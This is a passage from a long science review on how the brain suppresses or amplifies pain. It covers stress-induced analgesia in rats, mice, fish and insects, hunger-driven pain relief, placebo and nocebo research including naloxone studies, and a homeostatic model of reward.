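The disagreement of 1976 came partly from the timing of the shocks. In 1980 James Lewis, Timothy Cannon and John Liebeskind gave rats inescapable foot shocks, either intermittently for 30 minutes or continuously for 3 minutes. Both treatments made the rats much less sensitive to pain. Naloxone counteracted the effect of the intermittent shocks but not that of the continuous ones. Dexamethasone, a steroid that suppresses the body's release of stress hormones, did the same, which suggests that hormones also contributed to the opioid form. In the review *Intrinsic mechanisms of pain inhibition*, Terman, Shavit and colleagues, including Lewis, Cannon and Liebeskind, concluded that stress is a natural trigger for these systems and that the properties of the shock determine which one responds.

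The strength of a shock and the animal's control over it matter as well as its timing. In Chatterjee and Gebhart's *Failure to produce a non-opioid foot shock-induced antinociception in rats*, continuous shocks of 0.5 or 1 milliamp had no significant effect on the rats' tail-flick reflex. Shocks of 3 milliamps for two or three minutes suppressed the reflex for a long time, and naloxone weakened this effect, although the shocks were brief and continuous. Steven Maier and colleagues found that the opioid form of pain suppression depended partly on whether the rats could stop the shocks.

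For 25 years, researchers defined the non-opioid form mainly by what did not block it. Hohmann, Suplita and colleagues (2005), in *An endocannabinoid mechanism for stress-induced analgesia*, found a transmitter system that could account for it. Stress makes the PAG quickly produce two endocannabinoids, molecules made by the body that act on the same receptors as cannabis. Blocking these receptors in the PAG prevented stress from causing non-opioid analgesia. Drugs that slow the breakdown of either molecule strengthened the analgesia. Hohmann and colleagues concluded that the two molecules might produce the effect together.

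The brain therefore has at least two chemical ways to reduce pain under stress, so if naloxone fails to restore pain, the brain may still have suppressed it.

Researchers have since looked for the neurons that link stress to pain relief. Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *A septo-hypothalamic-medullary circuit directs stress-induced analgesia*, confined mice in a tube for an hour. Afterwards the mice took 3.9 seconds to flick their tails away from heat, compared with 2.1 seconds without restraint, and on a hot plate they licked their paws about half as often. When the researchers silenced inhibitory neurons in the dorsal lateral septum, a region of the forebrain, restraint no longer reduced the mice's response to heat.

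The septal neurons inhibit cells in the hypothalamus that would otherwise excite the pain-amplifying cells of the RVM. They were active when a mouse struggled in the tube, but not when it moved around its home cage or felt pain on the hot plate. When a researcher held a mouse by hand, the neurons fired while it struggled, became quieter when it could no longer move and fired again when it was released and could run. Attempts to escape seem to trigger these neurons.

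Shah and colleagues also produced analgesia by activating the neurons artificially. It lasted for up to 30 minutes, about as long as the analgesia after restraint. But the mice also had more stress hormone in their blood and behaved more anxiously, so this method did not separate pain relief from stress.

### Stress and pain in people

Researchers can't put people through an attack, so they have used milder threats. In *Stress-induced analgesia in humans*, Willer, Dehen and Cambier (1981) made volunteers repeatedly anticipate a painful shock to the foot. They measured how strong a noxious stimulus had to be to trigger a reflex that pulls the leg away. This measure doesn't depend on what people say about their pain. As the stress went on, the threshold gradually rose. Naloxone quickly lowered it to below its starting level.

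If opioids had been the only influence, naloxone should have returned the threshold to its starting level. Instead, the threshold fell below that level, which suggests that waiting for the shock had also made the volunteers more sensitive and that their own opioids had been masking this.

Roger Pitman and colleagues studied a learned threat in *Naloxone-reversible analgesic response to combat-related stimuli in posttraumatic stress disorder* (1990). Eight Vietnam veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and eight without it, matched for age and combat severity, watched a 15-minute video of dramatised combat. Each man took part twice under double-blind conditions, once with naloxone and once with a placebo. With the placebo, the men with PTSD rated a standard heat stimulus as 30% less painful after the video than before it. With naloxone, their ratings did not fall. The other veterans'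 ratings did not fall in either condition.

With only eight men in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. But the result is what Bolles and Fanselow's model predicts. A reminder of danger reduced pain even though nothing in the room could hurt the men, and it did so only in those who presumably still found such reminders frightening.

More ordinary stress has less consistent effects. al'Absi, Nakajima and Bruehl (2021), in *Stress and pain*, asked 84 people to speak in public and do mental arithmetic. Afterwards the participants could keep a hand in painfully cold water for longer, but not if they had been given naltrexone. The stress did not significantly change their responses to painful heat. An earlier study of people with phobias, by Janssen and Arntz, found no evidence that fear caused opioid analgesia.

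Naloxone is also a less precise tool than the researchers in these experiments assumed. Geber, Breimhorst and colleagues (2012), in *Naloxone inhibits not only stress-induced analgesia but also sympathetic activation*, gave it to 14 healthy people during mental stress. The drug reduced both the pain relief and the activity of the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. A person who is less stressed should have less stress-induced analgesia, so some of naloxone's effect on pain could be indirect.

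### When a threat makes pain worse

In *Fear and anxiety* (2000), Jamie Rhudy and Mary Meagher randomly assigned 60 people to three groups. One group received three brief shocks, another was only warned that shocks might come, and the third was left alone. They measured how soon participants pulled a finger away from radiant heat. As Rhudy and Meagher summarise the result in *Negative affect* (2003), people who had received shocks reacted less to the heat, while those waiting for shocks reacted more.

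Rhudy and Meagher call the response to actual shocks "fear" and the response to the warning "anxiety". The comparison is imperfect because the shocks were themselves unpleasant, and pain in one part of the body can reduce pain in another. Still, the result is a problem for the simplest version of Bolles and Fanselow's model, in which any expectation of injury should suppress pain.

The effect of threat on pain may depend on how close the danger is. An animal that suspects a predator is nearby, but has not yet started to fight or run, benefits from noticing every touch and pulling away early, as the sensitised squid did. Once the predator attacks, attending to a wound interferes with fighting or escaping. Fanselow later developed the original model along these lines, and placed pain suppression among the defences animals use around the moment of attack. Lannon, Jure and colleagues (2020),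 in *Does Threat Enlarge Nociceptive Reflex Receptive Fields?*, likewise propose that threats can increase pain because stronger reactions to danger help an animal survive.

Willer and colleagues' volunteers were also waiting for shocks, yet their reflexes weakened. Perhaps anticipation increases sensitivity from the start, and repeated stress then releases enough opioids to outweigh the increase. This would explain why the volunteers' thresholds fell so far under naloxone.

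Stress that continues for days can also increase pain. Rats forced to swim every day, for instance, can remain more sensitive to noxious stimuli for days after the last session. An animal under prolonged stress can't put off recovery until it is completely safe, and if it stopped responding to injuries throughout, it would accumulate a lot of damage.

### Hunger and thirst

Hunger, like fear, can be a reason to put off tending a wound, because an injured animal that lies still for too long could starve. In a 2018 study described in Neuroscience News' *Being Hungry Turns Off Perception of Chronic Pain*, Amber Alhadeff, Nicholas Betley and colleagues tested whether hunger reduces pain in mice that had not eaten for 24 hours.

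The hungry mice reacted much less than well-fed mice to the lasting pain of inflammation, as if they had been given an anti-inflammatory painkiller, but they still responded normally to acute pain. Well-fed mice learned to avoid a place where they had been in inflammatory pain, while hungry mice did not. So besides reducing the outward reaction, hunger had made the pain less unpleasant, or at least less effective at teaching the mice to stay away.

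The researchers then activated neurons in the hypothalamus that are active when a mouse is hungry. This reduced inflammatory pain in well-fed mice and again left acute pain intact. Only one subgroup had this effect, about 300 cells whose fibres reach the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem. These cells release the molecule neuropeptide Y there, and when the researchers blocked its receptors, the hungry mice's pain returned.

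In 2025 Betley and collaborators reported in *Nature* on the parabrachial neurons that respond to neuropeptide Y. According to Penn Today, these neurons fired briefly in response to acute pain but kept firing steadily during lasting pain, even when the animals' outward signs of pain had faded. Thirst and fear also reduced lasting pain through neuropeptide Y and these neurons. The neurons were scattered among many other cell types, not grouped in a distinct cluster as the researchers had expected. Betley suggests that this arrangement may let the brain reduce several kinds of pain at once.

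Eating can also slow an animal's reaction to acute pain, which hunger does not seem to do. Hayley Foo and Peggy Mason found that rats were slower to pull away from heat while they ate chocolate or swallowed sugar solution or water that the researchers ran into their mouths. Hungry mice still react normally to acute stimuli of this kind. The rats were well fed, so the effect did not depend on a shortage of food. Mason's laboratory found that ON and OFF cells also change their activity around urination, another act that is best finished without interruption.

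### Which pains are suppressed, and for how long

Hunger and attack seem to suppress different pains. A hungry mouse already knows about its inflamed paw, so more pain from the paw adds no new information, but the mouse still needs to react to a hot surface in its path. During an attack, new injuries are likely, and the animal can do little about them except get away. This may be why restraint slowed the response to fresh heat in Shah and colleagues' mice. Stress also reduced paw licking, which is a way of caring for the paw, but the mice still jumped as much as before to escape the hot plate.

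Sudden threats suppress pain only briefly. Restraint reduced pain in mice for up to half an hour, while hunger can last much longer, and presumably its effect on pain does too. The short duration of the threat effect makes it hard to explain all of Beecher's results by fear. Fear could well explain why a soldier did not notice a wound during the fighting. But Beecher questioned the soldiers in hospital many hours later, when by Bolles and Fanselow's account the fear should have subsided and the pain should have returned. The emergency-clinic patients whose pain usually began within an hour fit that account better. Beecher's own explanation, relief at having escaped, requires a different mechanism from fear.

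### The motivation-decision model

In Fields's motivation-decision model, the brain inhibits pain when a more important goal competes with it. This principle covers fear, hunger and reward. If the other goal matters more, the OFF cells keep firing and the animal carries on with what it is doing. If the threat to the body matters more, the OFF cells pause, the ON cells fire and the animal responds more strongly.

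In Bolles and Fanselow's model, fear always has priority over pain. Fields's model has no fixed order of priority. A large reward can suppress pain, just as a predator can, and a bad enough injury should prevail over a minor need. Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, found a pathway in mice through which pain can suppress feeding. When they activated parabrachial neurons that respond to noxious stimuli and connect to the hypothalamus, the mice ate less often and worked less hard for food. Hunger can also suppress pain in the same brainstem region.

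The model can explain almost anything unless researchers measure importance separately. If a rat ignores the heat and eats, one can say that food mattered more, and if it stops eating, that pain did. A better test is to vary the alternatives and predict the choice in advance. Researchers have done something like this with bumblebees. Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka report in *Descending control of nociception in insects?* (2022) that bees will put up with a noxious stimulus to reach sugar solution, but how readily depends on whether a more concentrated solution is available elsewhere.

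Evidence suggests that several parts of the brain control pain suppression, although the word "decision" can imply a single one. Fear suppresses pain through opioids and endocannabinoids in the periaqueductal gray and rostral ventromedial medulla, and hunger does so through neuropeptide Y in the parabrachial nucleus. These circuits are connected, but they could have evolved at different times and for different reasons.

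### How old is the gate?

Wolkers, Barbosa Junior and colleagues (2013), in *Stress-Induced Antinociception in Fish Reversed by Naloxone*, tested for stress-induced analgesia in the piauçu, a South American freshwater fish. Fish injected with formaldehyde under the skin swam fast and erratically. Other fish were first pressed against the side of the tank with a metal screen for 3 or 5 minutes, which raised the stress hormone cortisol in their blood more than tenfold. These fish did not swim more after a formaldehyde injection than after an injection of salt water. Restraint alone did not change how much they swam, so fatigue does not explain the result. The effect was still present 5 minutes after the restraint ended but was gone by 10 minutes.

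Naloxone blocked the effect of 3 minutes of restraint but not that of 5 minutes. As in rats, a small change in the stress changed whether the effect depended on opioids, although in rats the longer, intermittent treatment produced the opioid-dependent effect. Fish and mammals both have opioid receptors and enkephalin-like molecules. The simplest explanation is that their last common ancestor, more than 400 million years ago, could already use opioids to suppress responses to injury under stress. However, Wolkers and colleagues did not trace the circuit, so their results do not show whether the suppression comes down from the brain, as it does in mammals.

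Insects have no genes for opioids or opioid receptors, but they also respond less to harm in some circumstances. A male mantis doesn't resist while the female eats him during mating, which improves the survival of his offspring. Hungry fruit flies jump less readily from noxious heat. This effect apparently depends on the brain, because decapitated flies still react to heat but hunger no longer reduces the reaction. Gibbons and colleagues cite this experiment among other evidence that the brain is involved. A wasp that preys on cockroaches seems to exploit a similar system. After it stings a cockroach in the head, only a much stronger stimulus makes the cockroach escape.

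In 2023 *A descending inhibitory mechanism of nociception* provided direct evidence for such a pathway in fruit flies. Researchers had previously identified one only in mammals. The fly pathway uses drosulfakinin, a relative of cholecystokinin, which counteracts opioids in the mammalian RVM. Neuropeptide F, an insect relative of neuropeptide Y, suppresses fruit-fly larvae's responses to noxious stimuli but does not seem to do so in honeybees.

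These similarities may exist because the common ancestor of insects and mammals had a simple form of descending control, which each line then developed with its own chemistry. Or both lines may have evolved it separately from molecules they already had. The related molecules are evidence for common descent, but they have many functions in the body, so evolution could have put them to this use twice. Separate origins would be better evidence that the gate is useful, since natural selection would have produced it more than once.

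None of this proves that a fish or a fly feels pain. A reduced reaction shows only that something has weakened the link between a noxious stimulus and behaviour. Even people's reflexes do not always change with the pain they report. Gibbons and colleagues cite experiments in which people reported less pain but their reflexes stayed the same, and others in which their reflexes changed but their reports did not. They argue that descending control makes insect pain plausible, partly because researchers accept similar changes in behaviour as evidence of pain in mice. But a hungry fly would benefit from suppressing its escape response whether or not it consciously felt the heat.

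## Placebo pain relief: how expectation reaches the gate

People who take an inactive pill believing it is a painkiller often report less pain. This effect, called placebo analgesia, is probably the closest most people come to reducing their own pain by thinking about it. Hunger and danger give an animal a reason to suppress pain, but the pill does not, because it changes neither the injury nor the surroundings.

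### Wisdom teeth and naloxone

In the 1970s, Jon Levine and Howard Fields wanted to know whether naloxone affects ordinary pain in people. According to Last Word on Nothing's *The Really Big, Astounding Experiment That Changed Everything*, Fields was reluctant at first because he was a new assistant professor and they would be checking the work of two major figures in the field. They chose patients recovering from wisdom tooth removal because that pain starts and stops at predictable times.

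In *The mechanism of placebo analgesia*, Levine, Gordon and Fields (1978) gave each patient naloxone or a placebo three hours after surgery and again an hour later. Neither patients nor staff knew which was which. Patients who received naloxone reported more pain than those who received the placebo. The researchers then divided the patients whose first injection was a placebo into responders, whose pain fell or stayed the same, and non-responders, whose pain rose. When naloxone came second, it raised the responders' pain to the non-responders' average level but had no further effect on the non-responders, so it seemed to remove only the placebo effect.

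The 1978 study had no untreated group, so some "responders" may have been people whose pain would have levelled off anyway. Naloxone might also increase pain after surgery even without a placebo effect to block, since the stress of an operation can release opioids too. Gracely, Dubner and Wolskee tested this in *Placebo and naloxone can alter post-surgical pain by separate mechanisms* (1983) by giving naloxone in hidden infusions, separately from the placebo. Hidden naloxone made pain worse by itself, and a placebo still relieved pain after naloxone had blocked the opioid receptors. Together, these two effects could explain the 1978 result.

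Hidden infusions were an imperfect control. When a person started the infusion, patients still showed some placebo response, presumably because of subtle cues from the staff. Researchers replaced the person with a pump on a timer, and could then distinguish naloxone's blocking of part of the placebo relief from its blocking of the relief caused by surgical stress.

### Instruction and conditioning

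Placebo relief can come from what people hear about a treatment or from their experience of earlier treatments. Learning from earlier treatments is called conditioning. After several injections have relieved pain, an injection of salt water may relieve it too.

Amanzio and Benedetti (1999), in *Neuropharmacological Dissection of Placebo Analgesia*, studied both routes in 229 people. They stopped the blood flow to one of each person's arms with an inflated cuff, asked the person to squeeze a spring 12 times, and timed how long the pain took to become unbearable. Without treatment, it took about 13 or 14 minutes. They gave some people a single injection of saline and told them it was a powerful painkiller. Others first received a real painkiller on two consecutive days, either morphine or ketorolac, an anti-inflammatory drug that does not act on opioid receptors. The next day they received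 saline, described either as the same painkiller or as an antibiotic. Further groups went through the same procedures with naloxone in place of the saline.

| Drug on the two previous days | What people heard about the test injection | Effect of saline | Effect of naloxone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Powerful painkiller | Relief | No relief |
| Morphine | Same painkiller | Relief | No relief |
| Morphine | Antibiotic | Less relief | No relief |
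| Ketorolac | Same painkiller | Relief | Less relief |
| Ketorolac | Antibiotic | Relief | Relief |

Expectation therefore seemed to work through opioids, and conditioning through whatever system the earlier drug had used. People who had responded more to morphine also responded more to the saline that followed it. In a separate group, hidden naloxone did not change how long people could bear the cuff, so the objection to the dental study does not apply here.

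Each test group had only 13 to 17 people, and other laboratories have had mixed results. *Naltrexone during pain conditioning* cites some studies in which opioid blockers removed only part of the placebo relief and others in which they removed none. The "antibiotic" groups may also have expected some relief, despite what the researchers told them, because an injection had helped on two earlier days.

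Instruction and conditioning can also conflict. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* (Atlas, 2023) describes an experiment that used ketorolac to reduce pain and sumatriptan to change levels of cortisol and growth hormone. After several days, the researchers told half of each group that a new treatment would have the opposite effect, then gave everyone a placebo. The instruction reversed the placebo effect on pain but left the conditioned hormone response unchanged. Instructions could apparently override earlier experience only for the outcome people can feel.

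### From one hand to the spinal cord

A placebo can relieve pain in one part of the body without relieving it elsewhere. *Somatotopic activation of opioid systems by target-directed expectations of analgesia* (Benedetti et al., 1999) reports an experiment in which researchers injected capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under the skin of both hands and both feet. They then put an inactive cream on one of the four and said it was a strong local anaesthetic. Pain fell only where they had applied the cream, and naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, abolished the effect. This suggests that the placebo relieved pain through opioids acting on signals from that hand or foot, rather than by flooding the whole body with them.

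Pain relief confined to one region could be useful in a fight. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* proposes that one part of the PAG suppresses pain in the face while an animal confronts an attacker, and another part suppresses pain in the body while it flees. The rest of the animal would keep its normal sensitivity. This proposed map is much too coarse to pick out a single hand, so a placebo cream that relieves pain in only one hand must also depend on a more detailed representation of the body.

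Eippert, Finsterbusch and colleagues (2009), in *Direct Evidence for Spinal Cord Involvement in Placebo Analgesia*, looked for a placebo effect in the dorsal horn of the spinal cord. They put two identical inactive creams on men's forearms and described one as lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. To make the claim convincing, they secretly lowered the heat on the "lidocaine" skin from a level the men had rated 80 out of 100 to one they had rated 40. Then they scanned the men while applying the same heat to both treated areas.

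The 13 men whose scans were usable rated the heat at 52 on average with the "lidocaine" cream and 71 with the other, a reduction of 26%. The response in the dorsal horn also fell. This fits the idea that a belief can close the gate before the signal reaches the brain, but the statistical evidence was thin (p = 0.046 in a one-sided test for a decrease). Eippert and colleagues could not tell which cells had changed. They also could not tell whether the change was specific to pain, because they did not measure the response to harmless touch.

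All the men had taken part about seven months earlier in a placebo study, which Eippert (2009) reported in *Activation of the opioidergic descending pain control system*. In that study, naloxone weakened both the placebo effect and the link between the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain, and the PAG. This suggests a route from expectation to the descending system, but what happens in the spinal cord is hard to confirm with a scan. As *Harnessing the power of endogenous pain control mechanisms for novel therapeutics* explains, the cord is small, and heartbeat and breathing disturb the image.

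### When expectation makes pain worse

Expecting more pain can increase it, which researchers call the nocebo effect. Atlas describes an experiment in which researchers inflated a balloon in people's rectums. Beforehand, they promised one group a drug that relaxes the gut and told another group that they would receive naloxone, which would make the pain worse. Neither group received a drug. The second group reported more pain and showed a stronger response in the insula.

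The effect may also reach the spinal cord. *How Negative Experience Influences the Brain* summarises a study that used a sham capsaicin cream and secret changes in heat. When people expected the cream to increase their pain, their dorsal horn responded more to heat, in much the same area that responds to pain generally.

Nocebo effects seem easier to produce than placebo effects. According to Atlas, instruction and conditioning together relieve pain more than either does alone, but either alone increases pain about as much as the combination. In another study, conditioning with images shown too briefly to recognise could increase pain but not reduce it. This fits the smoke detector principle, since a false alarm usually harms an animal less than a missed injury.

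### Circuits in mice and rats

Researchers can teach a mouse to expect pain relief, even though they can't tell it that a cream contains lidocaine. In *Neural circuit basis of placebo pain relief*, Chen, Niehaus and colleagues (2024) put mice in a chamber with a painfully hot 48°C floor, next to a second chamber with a comfortable 30°C floor. Over three days the mice learned to cross to the cooler chamber. On the test day both floors were at 48°C, but the trained mice still preferred the second chamber. Once there, they took longer than untrained mice to lick their paws or jump. The relief lasted about 45 seconds.

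Naloxone abolished the relief if the mice received it during the test, but not if they received it only during training. The training did not make the mice less sensitive elsewhere. When the researchers closed the opening between the chambers, it made no difference which chamber the mice were in, so they apparently had to make the crossing to get relief.

Chen and colleagues traced the effect to neurons that run from the rostral anterior cingulate cortex to the pontine nucleus, a relay to the cerebellum that had no established role in pain. These neurons became more active over the days of training as mice crossed towards expected relief, but they did not respond to painful heat itself. Silencing the pathway with light largely removed the placebo effect, and activating it in untrained mice reduced pain. These results provide causal evidence, which human brain scans cannot.

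A rat study points to a more familiar route, the descending pain inhibitory system. Neyama, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opioidergic activation of the descending pain inhibitory system underlies placebo analgesia*, gave rats with nerve injuries the painkiller gabapentin for four days. On the fifth day, a saline injection also reduced their sensitivity to pain. The effect depended on neurons that run from the medial prefrontal cortex to the PAG. Cells with opioid receptors normally inhibit these neurons. When opioids quieten those cells, output to the PAG increases and the descending system suppresses pain. Opioids also release the brainstem's OFF cells from inhibition.

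Gabapentin is not an opioid, so by Amanzio and Benedetti's rule, conditioning with it should have produced relief that did not depend on opioids. Perhaps the rule is less general than it seemed in 1999, or the rats learned to expect relief, as people do. The mouse and rat studies also used different kinds of pain and training, and both pathways could contribute to placebo analgesia.

### How large is the effect?

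In 1955 Beecher, who had questioned the wounded soldiers in Italy, reviewed 15 trials and put the average effectiveness of placebos at about 35%. Benedetti (2022), in *Historical evolution of the scientific investigation of the placebo analgesic effect*, argues that doctors should abandon this figure. Beecher did not compare the patients with untreated people, some of whom would have recovered anyway.

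Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche compared placebos with no treatment in their Cochrane review *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions* (2010). Across 60 trials that measured pain, patients who took a placebo reported less pain than untreated patients, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. The effect was small and varied a lot between trials. The untreated patients knew they had received nothing, so the reviewers could not separate real relief from a tendency to give the answer that seems expected.

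Experiments designed to study placebos often find much larger effects. Benedetti cites research on patients recovering from surgery in which saline, injected in full view and described as a painkiller, worked as well as a hidden injection of 6 to 8 milligrams of morphine. One likely reason is that patients in an ordinary drug trial know they may get a placebo, while Eippert's volunteers were told they had a strong anaesthetic and then felt it seem to work.

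Expectation also contributes to pain relief when people take a real drug. Atlas and colleagues found that remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid, and the belief that one was receiving it each reduced pain, and that the two effects added together. Drug trials assume this when they subtract the placebo group's improvement from the treated group's. The assumption does not always hold. In a study of lidocaine, the effect of expectation depended on whether people had received the drug.

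### What does a placebo change?

A lower pain rating can mean that less of the nociceptive signal reached the brain. It can also mean that the brain received the same signal but treated it as less unpleasant or important, or that the person felt just as much pain and reported less.

In Amanzio and Benedetti's experiment, the placebo relief disappeared when the researchers secretly replaced saline with naloxone, although naloxone alone did not affect the pain. Politeness therefore cannot explain all of the effect, because people who give low pain ratings to please a researcher have no reason to stop when they don't know about the switch.

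It is harder to tell whether expectation reduces the transmission of pain signals or changes how the brain evaluates them. In an earlier experiment by Atlas and colleagues, people rated the same moderate heat about 20% less painful after a cue for low heat than after a cue for high heat. Every brain region that tracked temperature also responded less. But the regions that expectation changes most reliably, such as the insula and the anterior cingulate, respond to almost anything that attracts attention. Researchers therefore developed the neurologic pain signature, a weighted pattern of brain activity that tracks pain from noxious stimuli more specifically.

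Matthias Zunhammer and colleagues applied this measure to pooled scans of 603 people from 20 studies in *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (2018). Placebo treatment lowered pain ratings by 0.66 standard deviations but lowered the signature by only 0.08. In 2024 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues scanned 392 people in a single study. A placebo clearly reduced the pain they reported from heat and pressure. It did not lower the signature, but it did change activity in brain regions involved in motivation and value.

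These results suggest that a placebo mainly changes how the brain evaluates pain. If the spinal cord usually passed on much less of the signal, the signature should have fallen further. A borderline spinal result from thirteen men is weaker evidence than several hundred brain scans, but the gate may still close a little, or close more in some procedures than in others. For example, Atlas reports that cues predicting a particular level of heat can change the signature.

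The naloxone experiments are consistent with this conclusion because opioids act in the forebrain as well as in the brainstem and spinal cord. A placebo effect can therefore depend on opioids even if the spinal cord transmits as much as before. Relief that comes from a change in evaluation is still real, since unpleasantness is a large part of what makes pain painful. As with opioid drugs, a person could mind the pain less while the brain still keeps track of the damage.

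### What a person can do deliberately

Placebos may relieve pain even without deception, which people cannot easily arrange for themselves. Carvalho, Caetano and colleagues gave people with chronic low back pain pills that they openly described as placebos, in addition to their usual treatment. Pain fell by 1.5 points on the rating scale, compared with 0.2 points in people who had only their usual treatment. When the second group later took the pills, their pain also fell by 1.5 points.

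Both groups knew who was taking pills, so this trial cannot rule out biased reporting. A German trial with 127 patients, *The effect of Open-Label-Placebo on physical functioning in chronic low back pain*, also measured movement. After three weeks, patients on open-label placebos reported less pain and disability, but their spines were no more mobile. Three years later, the researchers found no difference between the groups in any outcome.

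In October 2026 Elisabeth Winkler, Regine Klinger and colleagues published a trial that compared open-label placebos with a real painkiller in 130 people with back pain. *Optimising treatment expectations in chronic lower back pain through observing others*, a protocol for a trial of this design, names the painkiller as metamizole. Half the people on each pill first watched an encouraging video. According to Feldy's *Open label placebo for chronic low back pain*, the placebo with the video eased pain about as much as the drug. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because chronic back pain fluctuates and two treatments can look equally good if neither does much.

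There is some evidence that an open-label placebo works through the same chemistry as a deceptive one. IASP, the International Association for the Study of Pain, describes an experiment in which a hidden injection of naloxone blocked the open-label placebo's pain relief. Benedetti suggests that the ritual of taking a drug may be enough to release opioids, much as a horror film can frighten people who know it is fiction.

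People can also direct their attention elsewhere. Oliva, Hartley-Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneous brain, brainstem, and spinal cord pharmacological-fMRI*, found that a network of endogenous opioids is involved in pain relief from distraction. Distraction is deliberate but limited, because attention given to something else is not available for the injury, and pain tends to draw it back.

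Hypnosis seems to work differently from placebos. In 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues gave people hypnotic suggestions that painfully hot water was either more or less unpleasant. The suggestions changed ratings of unpleasantness and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, but not activity in the somatosensory cortex, which registers a stimulus's location and intensity. In 1975, Avram Goldstein and Ernest Hilgard had reported that the opioid blocker naloxone did not reverse hypnotic pain relief.

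The evidence on meditation is less settled. *Neurobiological Aspects of Mindfulness in Pain Autoregulation* points out similarities with placebo analgesia, including a possible role for opioids. But Fadel Zeidan and colleagues found in 2016 that mindfulness meditation still relieved pain in people trained in it after they received naloxone.

All these methods influence pain indirectly. Someone can choose to take a pill, do a puzzle or practise meditation, but can't choose how much the pain will fall.

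### Does belief need support?

If belief alone controlled pain, people could simply decide that an injury did not hurt. One theory of why they can't treats felt pain as a compromise between what the brain expects and what the body signals, with each weighted by its precision, or how certain it is:

felt pain = (p₁ × expected pain + p₂ × signalled pain) / (p₁ + p₂)

Suppose a person expects pain of 30 and the signal from the body corresponds to 60. If the two are equally precise, the person feels 45. If the signal is three times as precise as the expectation, the person feels 52.5. A vague expectation should therefore relieve less pain than a confident one, and Atlas cites evidence that placebo relief increases with the precision of the expectation.

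A doctor's word can support an expectation of pain relief. Amanzio and Benedetti's volunteers got relief from a single injection after being told only that it was a powerful painkiller. But most of them had taken painkillers before, so the claim fit what they already knew about injections and pills.

An expectation that keeps failing should eventually lose its effect. *Placebo Response is Driven by UCS Revaluation* (Puviani and Rama, 2016) models this with prediction errors. The relief a person feels is the drug's effect plus a learned response. After each dose, the learned response changes by a fraction α of the prediction error, which is the difference between the relief felt and the relief expected. Suppose a drug gives 2 points of relief on its own and α is 0.5. With repeated doses, the learned response grows towards 2 points, bringing the total towards 4. If a placebo then replaces the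 drug, the first dose gives 2 points of relief, the second 1 and the third 0.5.

Chen and colleagues' mice roughly fit this pattern. The neurons that signalled expected relief were active at the first crossing, less active after the mice reached the second hot floor, and much less active by the last crossing. In people the decline can be slower. The German patients still reported less pain after three weeks on pills they knew were inert, which is hard to reconcile with a response that halves at every dose.

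One reason may be that expectations partly confirm themselves. A person who expects little pain feels somewhat less of it, and so has less evidence that the expectation was wrong. Atlas also describes people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps update expectations. Misleading cues affected their pain more than other people's, possibly because their expectations did not adjust when the heat didn't match the cue.

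Past relief can make a placebo work even when the person doesn't believe in it. In another experiment that Atlas reviews, researchers conditioned people to respond to a placebo and then revealed that it was inert. Learning this reduced the effect in people conditioned for one day, but the effect persisted in those conditioned for a week, although the two groups had similar expectations. The "antibiotic" injections also worked without any promise of relief. So support matters, but it can come from past relief that the person no longer takes as a reason to expect more.

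Changing people's expectations does not always relieve their pain. In *Change in pain expectations but no open-label placebo analgesia*, Friehs, Milde and colleagues (2024) changed what people expected to feel from painful heat, but the open-label placebo did not make the heat hurt less.

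## How far a brain can raise its own reward

In 1971 the physiologist Michel Cabanac reported that people who enjoyed a sweet solution when hungry found it unpleasant after swallowing a large amount of glucose. Bedard (1989) reports that hunger and fullness changed how pleasant Cabanac's volunteers found a taste, but not how strong it seemed. The glucose did not spoil the taste for people who had been dieting for a long time, which suggests that the brain takes account of the body's reserves as well as the last meal.

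The brain scales reward as well as pain, while still keeping track of the stimulus. But how much it scales reward depends on bodily need, which people can control only slowly and indirectly. Skipping lunch can make dinner more enjoyable, but a person can't simply decide to enjoy the tenth biscuit as much as the first.

### Reward as the relief of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of learning around this kind of pleasure. They describe the body by variables such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its set points. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

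r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose H is an animal's energy level, the set point is 100, and the drive to eat is D = (100 − H)² / 100. At H = 50 the drive is 25. A meal of 10 units lowers it to 16, so the meal's reward is 9. At H = 90 the same meal lowers the drive from 1 to 0, so its reward is only 1. At H = 100 it raises the drive from 0 to 1, so the meal is a punishment. This matches what Cabanac's volunteers said, but it fits rats less well, because a full stomach weakens their signs of enjoying sugar without producing signs of disgust.

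Needs also compete, so one unmet need can reduce the reward from meeting another. Suppose the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point, and an animal is 3 units short of food but not thirsty. A full meal lowers the drive from 3 to 0, a reward of 3. If the animal is also 4 units short of water, the drive starts at 5 (because 3² + 4² = 5²) and the same meal lowers it only to 4, a reward of 1. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of such competition, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reducing the appetite for phosphorus. Hunger also suppresses lasting pain in mice, which looks similar.

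In this theory, an animal can't collect extra reward by starving itself first, even though food is worth more to it when it is hungry. Letting H fall from 90 to 50 raises the drive from 1 to 25, which reduces reward by 24, and eating back up to 90 adds exactly 24. If the animal also discounts later rewards, as real animals do, it loses overall because the loss comes first. Keramati and Gutkin prove that for an animal that discounts, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time. Without discounting, the animal would be indifferent between staying healthy and making a dangerous detour that ended in the same state. People do sometimes skip lunch before a feast, so perhaps mild hunger reduces their reward less than the theory implies.

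The proof assumes that the brain correctly estimates what food and drink will do for the body. Digestion is slow, so the brain makes this estimate from taste and smell. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then replaced the green key with a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. Only the animals that could taste the water learned to peck the yellow key, so how rewarding the water was depended on its passing through the mouth. But when researchers delivered water by both routes at once, the animals stopped once their bodies had received the same total amount, however much of it had gone through the mouth.

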